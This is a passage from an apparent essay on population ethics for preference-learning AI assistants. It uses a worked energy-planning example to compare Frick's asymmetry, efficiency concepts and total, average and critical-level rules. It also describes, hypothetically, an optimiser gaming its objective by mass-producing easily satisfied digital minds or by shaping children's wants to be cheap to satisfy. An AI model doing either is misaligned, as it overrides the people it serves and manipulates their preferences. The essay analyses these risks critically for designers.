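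To explain the other half of the asymmetry, Frick proposes that we have a reason to ensure that, if we create a person, their life is at least worth living. We can comply by creating someone and giving them a good enough life, or by creating nobody. If a child's life is bound to be miserable, we can comply only by not creating the child, so we have a reason not to. If the child would be happy, we can comply either way, and we have no reason to prefer one to the other.

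To address the non-identity problem, Frick adds the Selection Requirement, which says that if we are going to create someone, and could create either of two people, we have a reason to create the one with the better life. This favours Conserve over Deplete, because the later people in Conserve have 8 each instead of 4. It favours neither option in the choice between Conserve and No births, because the community creates nobody under No births.

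Suppose an assistant compares these plans in pairs, and the reason to create people with better lives outweighs the 10 units that present people lose under Conserve. The assistant then ranks Conserve above Deplete. It ranks No births above Conserve, because present people have 10 each instead of 9. It is indifferent between Deplete and No births, because present people have 10 each under both and there is no moral reason to create happy people. These three judgements don't fit into any single ranking.

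Frick is willing to give up the principle that, roughly, the comparison between two options shouldn't depend on which other options are available. On his view, Deplete may be acceptable if the only alternative is No births, but objectionable once Conserve is possible. That is plausible for a couple choosing when to conceive, but it means that someone could change an assistant's recommendation by adding a plan to the list.

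A designer who insists on a fixed ranking of options has to move back towards Fehige's view. Suppose the assistant can create a preference and satisfy it fully, create it and satisfy it partly, or not create it. On a view like Frick's, satisfying it partly is wrong when full satisfaction requires no greater sacrifice, but not creating it is never wrong. If the permissible options must rank above the impermissible one, and the ranking must stay the same whatever other options are available, then not creating a preference is always better than creating one that will be partly frustrated.

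Critics deny that Frick has explained the asymmetry. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Against Conditional Beneficence*, points out that Frick lets the suffering of a person who doesn't yet exist count against creating them. Chappell thinks the person's happiness should count in favour of creating them in the same way. Both reasons concern a person who would exist if created, so the fact that they don't exist now can't rule out only one of the reasons. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones, but say that it relies on a further asymmetry that he doesn't explain.

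This criticism seems right about step 4. Frick shows that nobody is deprived when a happy person never exists, but nobody is relieved when a miserable person never exists either, so he needs a separate reason to think that only the bad outcomes matter. The comparison with promises doesn't provide one because, as Chappell puts it, breaking a promise is bad and keeping one is merely neutral, whereas a person's good life seems to be more than the absence of a bad one.

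Chappell also raises a problem about comparing different lives. If the Selection Requirement measures each life by how close it comes to the best life its owner could have, an assistant should create worms that reach 100 per cent of their small capacity for well-being rather than people who reach 99 per cent of theirs. Frick can avoid this by measuring all lives on one scale with no upper limit. But then a happy worm falls short of a happy human, although nothing has gone wrong in the worm's life.

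### Efficiency when the population can change

Economists often avoid adding up different people's utilities by asking only whether an outcome is efficient, meaning that no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In *Efficiency and endogenous fertility*, Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez (2019) explain that this test fails when parents choose how many children to have, because it needs a utility for people who are never born. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007) proposed two ways around this problem.

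Their first concept, A-efficiency, counts only people who are alive in both outcomes being compared. One outcome is better than another if none of these people are worse off and some are better off. For the original three energy plans, only the 10 present people count. They do best under Deplete, so it is the only A-efficient plan.

P-efficiency, the second concept, includes all potential people and assigns a utility to being unborn. If that utility is 0, P-efficiency rules out none of the three plans, because every switch between them makes someone worse off. For example, switching from Deplete to Conserve lowers 10 people from 4 to 0, and switching back lowers 10 other people from 8 to 0. If the designer assigns 5 instead, Conserve beats Grow. Present people have 9 under both plans, Conserve's later people have 8 instead of the 5 assigned to being unborn, and Grow's later people count as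 better off unborn, at 5 instead of 3.

A-efficiency settles the question by ignoring everyone born later, while P-efficiency depends on the number that nobody can observe. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt found cases where the number makes no difference. If parents care about their children, who care about theirs, and so on forever, then every A-efficient outcome is also P-efficient. This result doesn't apply to the energy example, because people there care only about their own lives.

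A-efficiency also gives strange results when an economy has more than two generations. In an example by Pérez-Nievas and colleagues, a couple would like two children, Alex and Robin, and would divide their wealth equally between them. If Alex is already their only heir, having Robin too would make Alex worse off. But if the parents had conceived a month earlier, their first child would have been someone else. On that view of identity, the only child has no claim against a plan with two different children, so the comparison depends on the parents' wish for two.

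By the same reasoning, if any of an ancestor's descendants don't spend their resources as she would like, she may replace them with others who do. When people care about only a limited number of later generations, Pérez-Nievas and colleagues prove that A-efficiency of this kind requires the economy to collapse in finite time. If we instead identify potential people by their birth order, the youngest children in every family must end up with almost no income of their own.

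Pérez-Nievas therefore proposes that the number assigned to the unborn should instead be the lowest utility a new person can have without making society worse off. It must be at least as high as the utility of somebody already living in the same generation, so adding a child who will be worse off than all her contemporaries never counts as an improvement. This rule stops parents from having more children and leaving each with less, but it gives little guidance on a new generation in which everyone is equally badly off, or equally easy to please.

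### The cheapest way to satisfy preferences

If satisfied preferences add value, an assistant can produce more value by giving people what they want, which often takes a lot of resources, or by creating preferences that are easy to satisfy. Human parents can't do much of the latter, because children start with preferences that are hard to satisfy and develop more. A capable machine might be able to build minds with whatever preferences it chose.

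*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes preferences that would be very easy to satisfy. A digital mind might want there to be at least fourteen stars, which there already are, or want someone to press a particular red button at least once. One press would satisfy every mind that wanted it, however many there were. If a preference is whatever best explains the behaviour of an intelligent, goal-directed system, a digital mind could have preferences without being conscious.

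In a fifth plan, Manufacture, present people fall to 4 each, and the community uses the resources it saves to run 1,000 digital minds whose only desire is for the red button to be pressed. Somebody presses it, so these minds have everything they want, and we suppose each has the full 12.

| Plan | Sum over everyone | Average over everyone | Total frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deplete | 140 | 7 | 100 |
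| Conserve | 170 | 8.5 | 70 |
| Grow | 180 | 4.5 | 300 |
| No births | 100 | 10 | **20** |
| Manufacture | **12,040** | **11.9** | 80 |

Taking the average kept the community from being harmed by Grow, but it doesn't help here, because the new minds are more satisfied than the people and adding them raises the average. Only the total of frustration doesn't count creating them as a gain, and it favours No births.

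A person who wanted to do good would probably notice that something had gone wrong before creating the thousandth mind, but an optimiser with this objective has no reason to stop, since every copy adds another 12. Uncertainty about human preferences doesn't help much either, because the assistant already knows what the minds it designs want, though it has to study Harriet to learn what she wants. Harriet can object to the plan, but her objection counts as one preference-holder's among 1,010. In the hotel example, her veto was valuable because the machine served only her preferences and could learn about them from the veto.

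Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways to create what they call super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Giving them easily satisfied wants is only one. Software is quick to copy, and it might run thousands of times faster than a brain, so that one calendar year would contain thousands of years of experience. Digital minds might also need much less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. These other ways don't depend on trivial wants, so ten minds with rich lives and an interest in philosophy would also have a strong claim to the energy.

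A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this list conflates cases where one digital mind gains more from a resource than one human would with cases where digital minds outweigh humans only because there are so many of them. The distinction matters to a designer because a limit on how much any one being can count would address the first case but not the 1,000 minds in Manufacture, none of which counts for more than a fully satisfied human.

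### What the possible restrictions give up

One response is to refuse to count silly preferences. Some philosophers already exclude sadistic preferences, or unreasonable ones such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others require that people endorse their own desires, or that satisfying a desire comes with joy or other signs of emotion. Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineers could build minds that meet all these conditions. A mind could want love, knowledge, friendship and achievement, get them in virtual reality using few resources, and be glad that it wanted them. The restriction would exclude the red button but not the general strategy. It would also require the designer to decide which human wants are reasonable, although Russell wanted to avoid installing one set of values.

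The designer could instead equalise the strength of everyone's preferences, for example by putting each being's utilities on a scale from 0 to 12. That prevents anyone from gaining influence by wanting things more intensely. But Shulman and Bostrom note that a method based only on the structure of preferences might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind. Equalising strength also doesn't rule out Manufacture, which requires only that each being have equal weight.

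Russell's own scheme covers only human preferences, so it excludes digital minds. This blocks Manufacture as described, but it also ignores beings that might be able to suffer. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle of non-discrimination under which two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A detailed simulation of a human brain would be the hardest case to exclude. Even if only humans count, a milder version of the problem remains, because the assistant could still favour the birth of children with contented temperaments and modest ambitions.

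Counting only existing people removes any reason to create new ones, human or digital, but it also favors Deplete again. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, the protection ends if somebody else creates the minds, since they then exist and have claims like everyone else's. A government that paid every mind an equal basic income might have to cut it below what a human needs to survive. If it rationed payments by how much each recipient would benefit, it might have to choose between a year of life for a digital mind and a day for a human.

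A compromise would count new beings but give them less weight. In the energy example, Manufacture beats every other plan once the weight of people and minds created later is just over 0.005. With 10,000 minds instead of 1,000, a tenth of that weight would be enough. Any fixed weight above zero fails to keep Manufacture from winning if the assistant can make enough copies.

The procreation asymmetry does better, because it gives happy new minds no weight but still counts miserable ones. However, it gives up the idea that a good future is worth creating for the sake of the people in it. Nils Holtug has pointed out that if the last people on Earth could found a civilisation of billions, nearly all of them happy and a few miserable, the asymmetry seems to imply that they shouldn't. Frick argues that the asymmetry is compatible with caring about humanity's survival, because humanity itself has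 value. An assistant that serves only preferences could include this value only if someone wanted it.

Some versions of the asymmetry still give an optimiser a reason to create satisfied minds. Shulman and Bostrom mention views on which there is no general reason to create happy beings, but there is an obligation to keep the total utility of the future above zero. If the future would otherwise contain 100 units of misery, the assistant could meet this obligation by creating nine button-loving minds with 12 units of utility each, without reducing the misery.

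Shulman and Bostrom would look for a division of resources that different views can accept. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. For someone who adds up well-being, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. For humans, it might be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, if advanced technology makes the world so rich that a tiny share is still a fortune. The bargain is attractive where resources are that plentiful, but in the energy community, 0.01 per cent of the resources would leave 10 people with almost nothing.

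The bargain also has to last after digital minds outnumber people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on reproduction, and defend them by imagining that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would surely introduce permits, or require parents to put up money for each child's support. If people could copy themselves, they might have to share one vote with their copies. Such rules restrict a freedom most people now take for granted, but they suit an assistant that serves preferences better than the other restrictions do, because its designer can forbid it to create preference-holders without permission and still let it count, at full weight, any that come to exist.

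Another suggestion is to build digital minds that want humans to keep their share. Every party to the bargain would then support it, some because engineers had designed them to. Many people would object to designing a child's loyalties in this way. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a programmer has no neutral default, since a new machine mind must start with some preferences. That may excuse the programmer, but the minds' support gives the assistant no independent evidence that the bargain is fair, because their designers chose that preference for them.

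## Decide how the number of people counts

Even with limits on who may create new minds, the assistant needs a way to judge whether the community should have 10 children or 30. It has to score populations of different sizes, and most ways of scoring them depend on where zero lies on the utility scale, which people's choices don't show.

### Why choices cannot reveal the zero point

A person's choices between lotteries don't determine the unit or the zero of the utility scale, a standard result that *Measure of Morality* (2025) restates. Putting everyone on a common scale settles the unit, but a designer could still add a constant k to everybody's utility. This would change the totals for Deplete and Conserve by 20k, because each contains 20 people, and the total for Grow by 40k, because it contains 40.

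| Constant added to everyone's utility | Deplete | Conserve | Grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 170 | **180** |
| −0.5 | 130 | **160** | **160** |
| −1 | 120 | **150** | 140 |
| −3 | 80 | **110** | 60 |

Conserve beats Deplete by 30 in every row, as Harsanyi's theorem for fixed populations would lead you to expect. Grow goes from first place to last. (Giving absent people a score of a, as in the previous section, has the same effect on the ranking as setting k to −a.)

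Everyone in the community would behave the same way in every row, so watching them for longer won't help. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking k = 0 and k = −1 are equally likely. After a lifetime of observing Harriet, it would still think so, and it would still give Conserve and Grow the same expected total, 160. Russell's second principle makes the machine uncertain so that it will learn, but the behavior it observes here can't reduce its uncertainty about k.

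### Setting death at zero

Russell cites a proposal by the mathematician John Isbell for setting everyone's utility scale, with immediate death at 0 and the best possible life at 1. An assistant could apply this to living people, because people reveal how much they want to avoid death whenever they decide whether to wear a seat belt or take a dangerous job.

To try it on the energy plans, suppose the best life has a utility of 12 on the original scale and immediate death has a utility of d. Someone with a utility of u then scores (u − d)/(12 − d).

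| Utility of immediate death | Deplete | Conserve | Grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12.9 | 15.0 | **18.6** |
| 2 | 10.0 | **13.0** | 10.0 |

Grow wins whenever d is below 0.5. The more people dread death, the lower d is, so the assistant would recommend a larger population to a community more afraid of dying. A strong wish to go on living is some evidence that life is good. But people also dread death because they fear the process, have unfinished plans or would leave a grieving family behind, and none of these reasons applies to someone who never exists.

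Death also differs from never existing because it happens at a particular time. A woman in the last painful weeks of a wonderful life may prefer to die at once, which gives her remaining future a negative score, but it would be absurd to conclude that she should never have been born. For someone not yet conceived, it is unclear when an "immediate" death would occur. Isbell's zero may be useful for comparing living people with one another, but it doesn't measure what is gained by adding a person.

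*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) offers a more promising zero. It defines a neutral life as one that is as good for the person living it as something that makes a life neither better nor worse. For a hedonist, that could be an experience that is neither pleasant nor painful. An assistant could look for stretches of life that people don't mind having or missing, such as an hour of dreamless sleep, and call a life neutral if it is no better or worse than those stretches. This doesn't require anyone to compare living with dying or with never existing.

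But like Frick's comparison with a permanent coma, it shows only when a life is neutral for the person living it. A designer could still reasonably think a new life should be well above neutral before it counts as an improvement. From here on, 0 on the example's scale means a neutral life.

### Five rules for comparing populations

Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the main rules philosophers have proposed. When the number of people is fixed, these rules all rank outcomes the same way as total utility. Let n be the number of people and ū their average utility.

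- The total rule scores a population at nū.
- The average rule scores it at ū.
- The critical-level rule scores it at n(ū − α). Adding someone is an improvement only if their utility is above the critical level α, which is usually positive.
- The critical-range rule uses a range of critical levels instead of one. A population is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in the range.
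- The variable-value rule scores a population at ū × g(n), where g rises with n but flattens out towards a ceiling. New people add a lot when there are few others and very little when there are many.

The table sets α at 2, uses a range from 0 to 1, and takes 20n/(n + 20) as g(n), which never reaches 20.

| Rule | Deplete | Conserve | Grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 140 | 170 | **180** |
| Average | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
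| Critical level of 2 | 100 | **130** | 100 |
| Critical range from 0 to 1 | 120 to 140 | 150 to 170 | 140 to 180 |
| Variable value | 70 | **85** | 60 |

Under the critical-range rule, Conserve and Grow are both better than Deplete at every critical level. The rule doesn't rank Conserve against Grow, because Grow is better if the critical level is 0 and worse if it is 1.

The average rule is the only one here that needs no zero, because adding k to everyone raises every average by k and leaves the ranking unchanged. This makes it attractive to a designer who wants to rely on preferences alone. For each of the other rules, the designer has to supply a number, which can change the result. For example, the critical-level rule ranks Conserve above Grow if α is above 0.5. If the variable-value rule uses cn/(n + c) in place of 20n/(n + 20), it ranks Grow above Conserve once the ceiling c is above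 320.

### How small improvements lead to the Repugnant Conclusion

Under the total rule, adding enough people can make up for any fall in the quality of their lives. Conserve's 20 people have 170 units of utility in total. A population of 17,001 people with 0.01 each has 170.01, so the total rule ranks it higher, although each of those lives is barely better than neutral. The same arithmetic works for any starting population, however large and happy, so the total rule leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

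Giving up the total rule is not enough to escape, because Parfit had another route to the same place. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, set it out with three populations, and the numbers here are invented to match:

1. In A, 10 people have a utility of 10 each.
2. In A+, the same 10 people still have 10 each, and there are 10 more people with 6 each. Nobody is worse off than in A and the new people have good lives, so A+ seems no worse than A.
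3. In B, all 20 people have 8.5 each. The total is higher than in A+ (170 against 160), so is the average, and everyone is equal. B seems better than A+.

If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B seems to be better than A. The same argument can then be repeated from B. Each round doubles the population by adding people at 60 per cent of the existing level, then puts everyone at 85 per cent of that level. After 43 rounds there are about 88 trillion people with just under 0.01 each. An assistant that found each step reasonable could lead a community to this outcome through a series of recommendations.

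To stop this, a designer can deny that A+ is no worse than A, deny that B is better than A+, or deny that these two judgements together imply a preference for B over A. Chappell and colleagues describe one way to do the third. If A and A+ are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, B can be better than A+ without being better than A.

### What the other rules get wrong

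By the average rule, the first step makes things worse, because the average falls from 10 in A to 8 in A+. But the rule also counts some terrible additions as improvements. If the only person in the world has a utility of −100, adding a million tormented people at −99 each raises the average to about −99. The total rule counts the same addition as a loss of 99 million.

These rules also create an important practical problem for a machine that learns from behaviour. Greaves explains that they apply to everyone who ever lives, including the dead, but the average in the table covers only the present people and those born later. Suppose that 1,000 people lived before them, with neutral lives on average. The averages are then about 0.167 for Conserve and 0.173 for Grow, so the assistant changes its recommendation to Grow. If those 1,000 people had a utility of 5 each, it would go back to Conserve.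 With a long enough history, the average rule behaves like a critical-level rule that sets α at the average utility of everyone who has ever lived. The assistant would have to find out how happy past generations were before it could give advice about energy, and it can't observe their behaviour.

This is also why the average rule doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If past lives were neutral on average, the rule will favour adding a vast number of barely good lives over a few excellent ones. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that rival rules in general have repugnant implications when a population includes people the choice doesn't affect.

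The variable-value rule seems to do better in this case. With a ceiling of 20, a population whose members have 1 each can never score more than 20, however large it is, while Conserve scores 85. But it is hard to decide where the curve should flatten. If it flattens early, enough people have already lived to put the world on the flat part, where the rule behaves like the average rule. If it flattens late, the rule behaves like the total rule for any likely population. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, combined such rules with plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time, and found implications that should repel anyone who rejects the total rule because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

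A positive critical level blocks Parfit's conclusion, because adding a life at 0.01 counts as making the world worse. But it can also favor adding miserable people over adding people with good lives. Start with 1,000 people at 10 each, and compare adding 10 miserable people at −5 each with adding 1,000 people whose lives are modestly good, at 1 each. If α is 2, the first addition gives 7,930 and the second gives 7,000, so the assistant would add the miserable people. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. The name is a little unfair, as Chappell and colleagues note in discussing the average rule, because the rule doesn't treat misery as good. Its mistake, if it is one, is to treat a modestly good life as bad. The average rule and the variable-value rule make the same choice in this example.

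Raising the critical level eases one problem but worsens another. With α at 2, a population of 13,001 people at 2.01 each still ranks above Conserve. Greaves observes that this may be acceptable if a life at the critical level is already fairly good. But the Sadistic Conclusion gets worse, because more good lives count as losses and the rule allows deeper misery to avoid them.

The critical-range rule avoids both conclusions by leaving many populations unranked. It never ranks the miserable addition above the modest one, or the 17,001 people at 0.01 above Conserve. Unfortunately, it doesn't rank Conserve above them either. Chappell and colleagues think this rule faces less severe objections than the others. Its incomplete ranking also has some appeal for a machine that defers to people, because the assistant could rule out Deplete and let the community choose between Conserve and Grow.

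An assistant can't treat every unranked pair as a free choice, though. Suppose there is a slightly worse version of Conserve, in which later people have 7.9 each instead of 8. The rule can't rank it against Grow, just as it can't rank Grow against Conserve. If the assistant allowed both switches, the community could move from Conserve to Grow and then to the worse version of Conserve. To prevent this, the assistant would need to remember which plans the community had already passed up.

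### Why no rule satisfies everyone

Greaves describes an ingenious formula that Theodore Sider constructed in 1991 as a counterexample and did not himself believe. It orders people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. If every weight is 1/1.1 times the previous one, any number of people with a welfare of 0.01 each add up to less than 0.11, so the formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding a good life also never makes things worse.

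But the best-off people get the largest weights. If Jim has 100 and Bob has 20, the formula gives 118.2. If they have 61 each, it gives only 116.5, even though the total is higher and the split is equal. An assistant that used this formula would take from the poor to give to the rich, even if that slightly reduced the total.

Several philosophers and economists have proved that this pattern is unavoidable. Arrhenius shows that no ranking of populations can meet all five of these conditions:

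- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- Raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones makes up for a slight loss to one other person.
- Taking slightly from one well-off person is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- There is some number of miserable lives so bad that adding them is no better than adding any number of good lives.
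- There is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good ones.

The conditions are very weak. The last two, for instance, let you choose how many excellent lives there are and how terrible the terrible lives are. The proof repeats the small trades in the second and third conditions until they add up to very large ones, then shows that the resulting comparisons contradict the other conditions.

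Most earlier theorems required a ranking to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so anyone prepared to accept that conclusion could easily escape them. Arrhenius's last condition rules out a worse result, which he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Here, a population made up of people in torment and a multitude with barely good lives ranks above a population with excellent lives. The total rule implies this, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of torment.

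The average, critical-level and variable-value rules all break the fourth condition, and Sider's rule breaks the third. The critical-range rule breaks the fourth and fifth, but only because it does not make comparisons that those conditions require.

Some philosophers try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by questioning how it measures welfare. Arrhenius assumes, in effect, that a finite number of small steps leads from an excellent life down to a barely good one. Someone who thinks friendship is infinitely better than chocolate could deny this. That objection is hard to apply to Russell's machine, because it uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are ordinary numbers, and a finite number of small steps connects any two of them.

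Having the assistant follow moral rules instead of ranking outcomes doesn't help much. Greaves reports that Arrhenius has proved similar theorems about which of two populations one ought to choose, and an assistant that recommends energy plans has to make that choice either way.

### Extending Harsanyi's theorem

Economists and philosophers have proposed quite a few fundamental axioms of the kind Russell thought were missing, and have proved versions of Harsanyi's theorem that allow the population to vary. Since people can't rank outcomes in which they never exist, these theorems must replace Harsanyi's Pareto condition.

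Spears and Zuber (2022), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, use the condition that if two possible people have different chances of existing, it is better to give the higher utility to the one who is more likely to exist. Suppose one has a 90 per cent chance of existing and the other a 10 per cent chance, and the assistant can choose which of them would have a utility of 8 and which would have 4 if they exist. Giving 8 to the likelier person yields an expected total of 7.6, compared with 4.4 for the reverse. The assistant can make this choice without judging whether existing is better than not existing.

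Together with some basic axioms, this condition is equivalent to a rule that Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson put forward in 1998. The assistant maximises the expected value of

[φ(u₁) − φ(α)] + [φ(u₂) − φ(α)] + … + [φ(uₙ) − φ(α)],

where the sum covers everyone who exists. The function φ rises with utility and can give extra weight to the badly off. If φ leaves utilities unchanged, this is the critical-level rule.

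The condition doesn't determine α. In the example, the expected number of people is one whichever person gets the 8, so the rule subtracts α once in each case and the difference between 7.6 and 4.4 stays the same whatever α is. The theorem requires adding up people's utilities after subtracting a critical level from each, but the designer still has to choose the level.

Harsanyi assumed that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) derives this from weaker assumptions, including a dominance principle, which says roughly that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens. When the population varies, the resulting rule ranks options by expected total utility. Like a critical-level rule, it leaves a level to be set, because a total has to be measured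 from some zero and Harriet's choices don't reveal one.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, put all comparisons of how well off people are, within one life and between lives, into a single ranking of the prospects a person might face. They prove that this ranking determines the overall ranking, and that if the ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory, the overall ranking must follow expected total utility. The theorem also covers varying populations. Before the assistant can compare Grow with Conserve, somebody has to decide where the possibility of never existing belongs in the ranking of prospects, and that decision will affect the recommendation.

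A designer who would rather not choose one critical level could use an incomplete overall ranking, which can leave some populations unranked. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) allow this in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* Their axioms lead to a rule with a set of critical levels, much like the critical-range rule, and the designer then has to choose the set.

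So the axioms Russell wanted exist, and they narrow the choice of rules. They favour rules that add people up one by one, which let the assistant ignore the people of the Bronze Age when it compares energy plans. They exclude the average rule and the variable-value rule, which make the value of a new life depend on how many other people there are or how well off they are. But Russell wanted axioms partly because he feared a machine whose calculations led to the Repugnant Conclusion, and these axioms do little to prevent that. A critical level of zero leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and a higher one leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Peter Eckersley, whose paper Russell cites, concluded from such theorems that powerful AI systems shouldn't have a single exact objective.

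### Whether the Repugnant Conclusion has to be avoided

A designer might decide that the total rule is right after all. This became easier to defend when 29 philosophers, economists and others published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of the field. They neither say that the conclusion is true nor endorse the total rule.

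They reached this agreement for different reasons, and each may reject some of the others' reasons. One reason is that intuitions about the case are unreliable. People can't picture trillions of lives, they are bad at adding up many small amounts, and they may imagine themselves in the two populations and pick the one they would rather live in. They may also take "barely worth living" to describe a bad life. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, had already argued that every theory designed to avoid the conclusion has consequences that are harder to believe. He therefore thinks the intuition against it is one of the best candidates for revision.

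Arrhenius's theorem strengthens that argument, because it shows that we have to reject at least one of the conflicting intuitions. The argument also gives the designer a reason to be careful about learning population ethics from ordinary people's reactions. If Huemer is right, an assistant that copied those reactions would copy their errors. But the intuition that the Very Repugnant Conclusion is false doesn't depend on misjudging mediocre lives. It comes mostly from the people in torment, and we can see that their lives are bad without having to grasp large numbers.

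Another reason is practical. The Repugnant Conclusion depends on an enormous population that may never be possible, so rules that imply it may agree with rules that don't in every decision people actually face. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) gives both practical and theoretical arguments for treating the conclusion as less important. This is reassuring for a government setting a carbon tax, but less so for a machine that could run vast numbers of digital minds, since it may be able to create such a population.

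The statement also drew criticism. Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, attacks one of its signatories, the philosopher William MacAskill, who defends the Repugnant Conclusion in a later book by arguing that its premises are nearly indisputable. Hyde replies that this makes the argument a paradox and is no reason to accept its conclusion. He is right that an argument's validity doesn't settle whether to accept its conclusion or reject a premise. But anyone who rejects a premise still has to say which one and accept the consequences.

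Others are still looking for rules that avoid the conclusion. Sakamoto (2023) describes a class of rankings that avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions while meeting several standard axioms, including one that favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people. He also shows that stronger versions of the requirement to avoid both conclusions lead to new impossibility results.

Even if the signatories are right, the designer still has to choose a rule. The total and average rules disagree about the energy plans, where the largest population is 40 people and the worst life has a utility of 3. The disagreement therefore doesn't require huge populations or lives barely better than neutral. Whether 30 people at 3 are a better next generation than 10 people at 8 is an ordinary planning question, and the assistant can't answer it until someone tells it what an extra life at 3 is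 worth.

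## Estimate preferences that nobody yet has

A real assistant, unlike the one in the energy example, would have to estimate later people's utilities. Under Russell's third principle, the evidence for these is human behaviour, but later people haven't done anything yet, and what they come to want will depend partly on the assistant's advice.

### What the living and the dead reveal

The assistant can be confident that people in 2200 will dislike being cold or ill, because people avoid pain, hunger and thirst, and Russell notes that human biology has stayed fairly constant (p. 241). He attributes people's other preferences to culture and family. He suggests that children may constantly infer their parents' and peers' preferences from their behaviour, much as the machines he proposes would, and then adopt those preferences as their own.

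If he is right, parents' behaviour is evidence about their children. Chowdhury, Sutter and Zimmermann (2022), in *Economic preferences across generations and family clusters*, studied 542 families in rural Bangladesh. They found that children's preferences about risk, waiting and other people's payoffs were positively correlated with those of both parents.

This kind of evidence weakens quickly with each generation. Suppose the correlation between parents' and children's preferences is 0.4 (an invented figure) and each generation learns only from the one before. The correlation is then 0.16 with grandchildren and 0.064 with great-grandchildren. A change that affects every family at once may also not show up in correlations between relatives. Tall parents tend to have tall children, but a whole generation can still be taller than the last. Similarly, an assistant in ancient Rome could have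 predicted quite well that later people would get hungry, but not that they would dislike gladiator fights.

Growing uncertainty about what future people will want can act like a discount on them, even if the designer gives everyone equal weight. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance in each generation that people want the same things as the generation before. Once wants have changed, the resources that Conserve saves are worth no more to anyone than what Deplete leaves behind. Conserve's expected advantage for 10 later people is 28 if the plans affect the first generation, 19.6 for the second, 13.7 for the third and 9.6 for the fourth. Present people lose 10 under Conserve, so the assistant recommends Deplete if the later people affected belong to the fourth generation.

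### Wants that the assistant helps to form

Russell distinguishes two ways preferences can seem to change (pp. 241–242). In a preference update, someone learns what she already preferred. For example, Harriet may be sure she would hate durian until she tastes some in a fruit salad and finds it sublime. In a preference change, the preference itself becomes different. Russell's extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery.

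He sees two problems with preference change. The first is whether to follow a person's present or later preferences, which is a real dilemma in medicine because seriously ill people often change their minds about treatment. The second is that nobody seems to have a rational basis for choosing to change their own preferences. If Harriet prefers A to B, she seems to have no reason to undergo an experience that would make her choose B.

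Neither category fits a newborn very well. She may have a genetic dislike of durian that she will discover later, but she has no hidden opinion about holidays, privacy or how warm a house should be. Her upbringing forms those preferences for the first time. She has no earlier adult self whose wishes the assistant could protect, as Ulysses' sailors did when they followed his earlier orders and ignored his pleas while the Sirens sang.

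Russell argues that machines can't follow a rule against ever changing anyone's preferences, because they change people's experiences, and experiences change preferences. An assistant that helps run schools, choose the news or design institutions affects what whole generations want. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect that people may turn to assistants when choosing life goals, and that assistants could influence "who we want to be and to become".

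A machine also has an incentive to use this influence to make preferences easier to satisfy. Russell's example is social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable than by learning what they like.

The energy plans show how strong the motive can be. Suppose a later person's utility is 12 minus any shortfall between the living standard they want and the one they have. After an ordinary upbringing, they want a standard of 12. The assistant can also recommend lessons in contentment, which lower each present person's utility by 0.5 and teach children to want a standard of only 4.

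| Plan | Standard later people get | Standard they want | Utility of each later person | Sum over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deplete | 4 | 12 | 4 | 140 |
| Conserve | 8 | 12 | 8 | 170 |
| Deplete with lessons | 4 | 4 | 12 | **215** |
| Conserve with lessons | 8 | 4 | 12 | 205 |

Better conditions add 30 to the total and lessons add 75. Once the community has the lessons, saving resources is a waste, because later people don't want what the savings would give them. An assistant that takes the average makes the same recommendation. If Grow is available too, lessons raise its total to 415, since 30 people can be nearly content with very little. The assistant can get these results just by changing the curriculum, without creating a new kind of mind.

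Teaching children to want less may be kind if resources really are scarce, and Stoics and Buddhists have recommended it for centuries. But the designer should worry because the assistant recommends these lessons whether or not resources are scarce, and then recommends making resources scarce.

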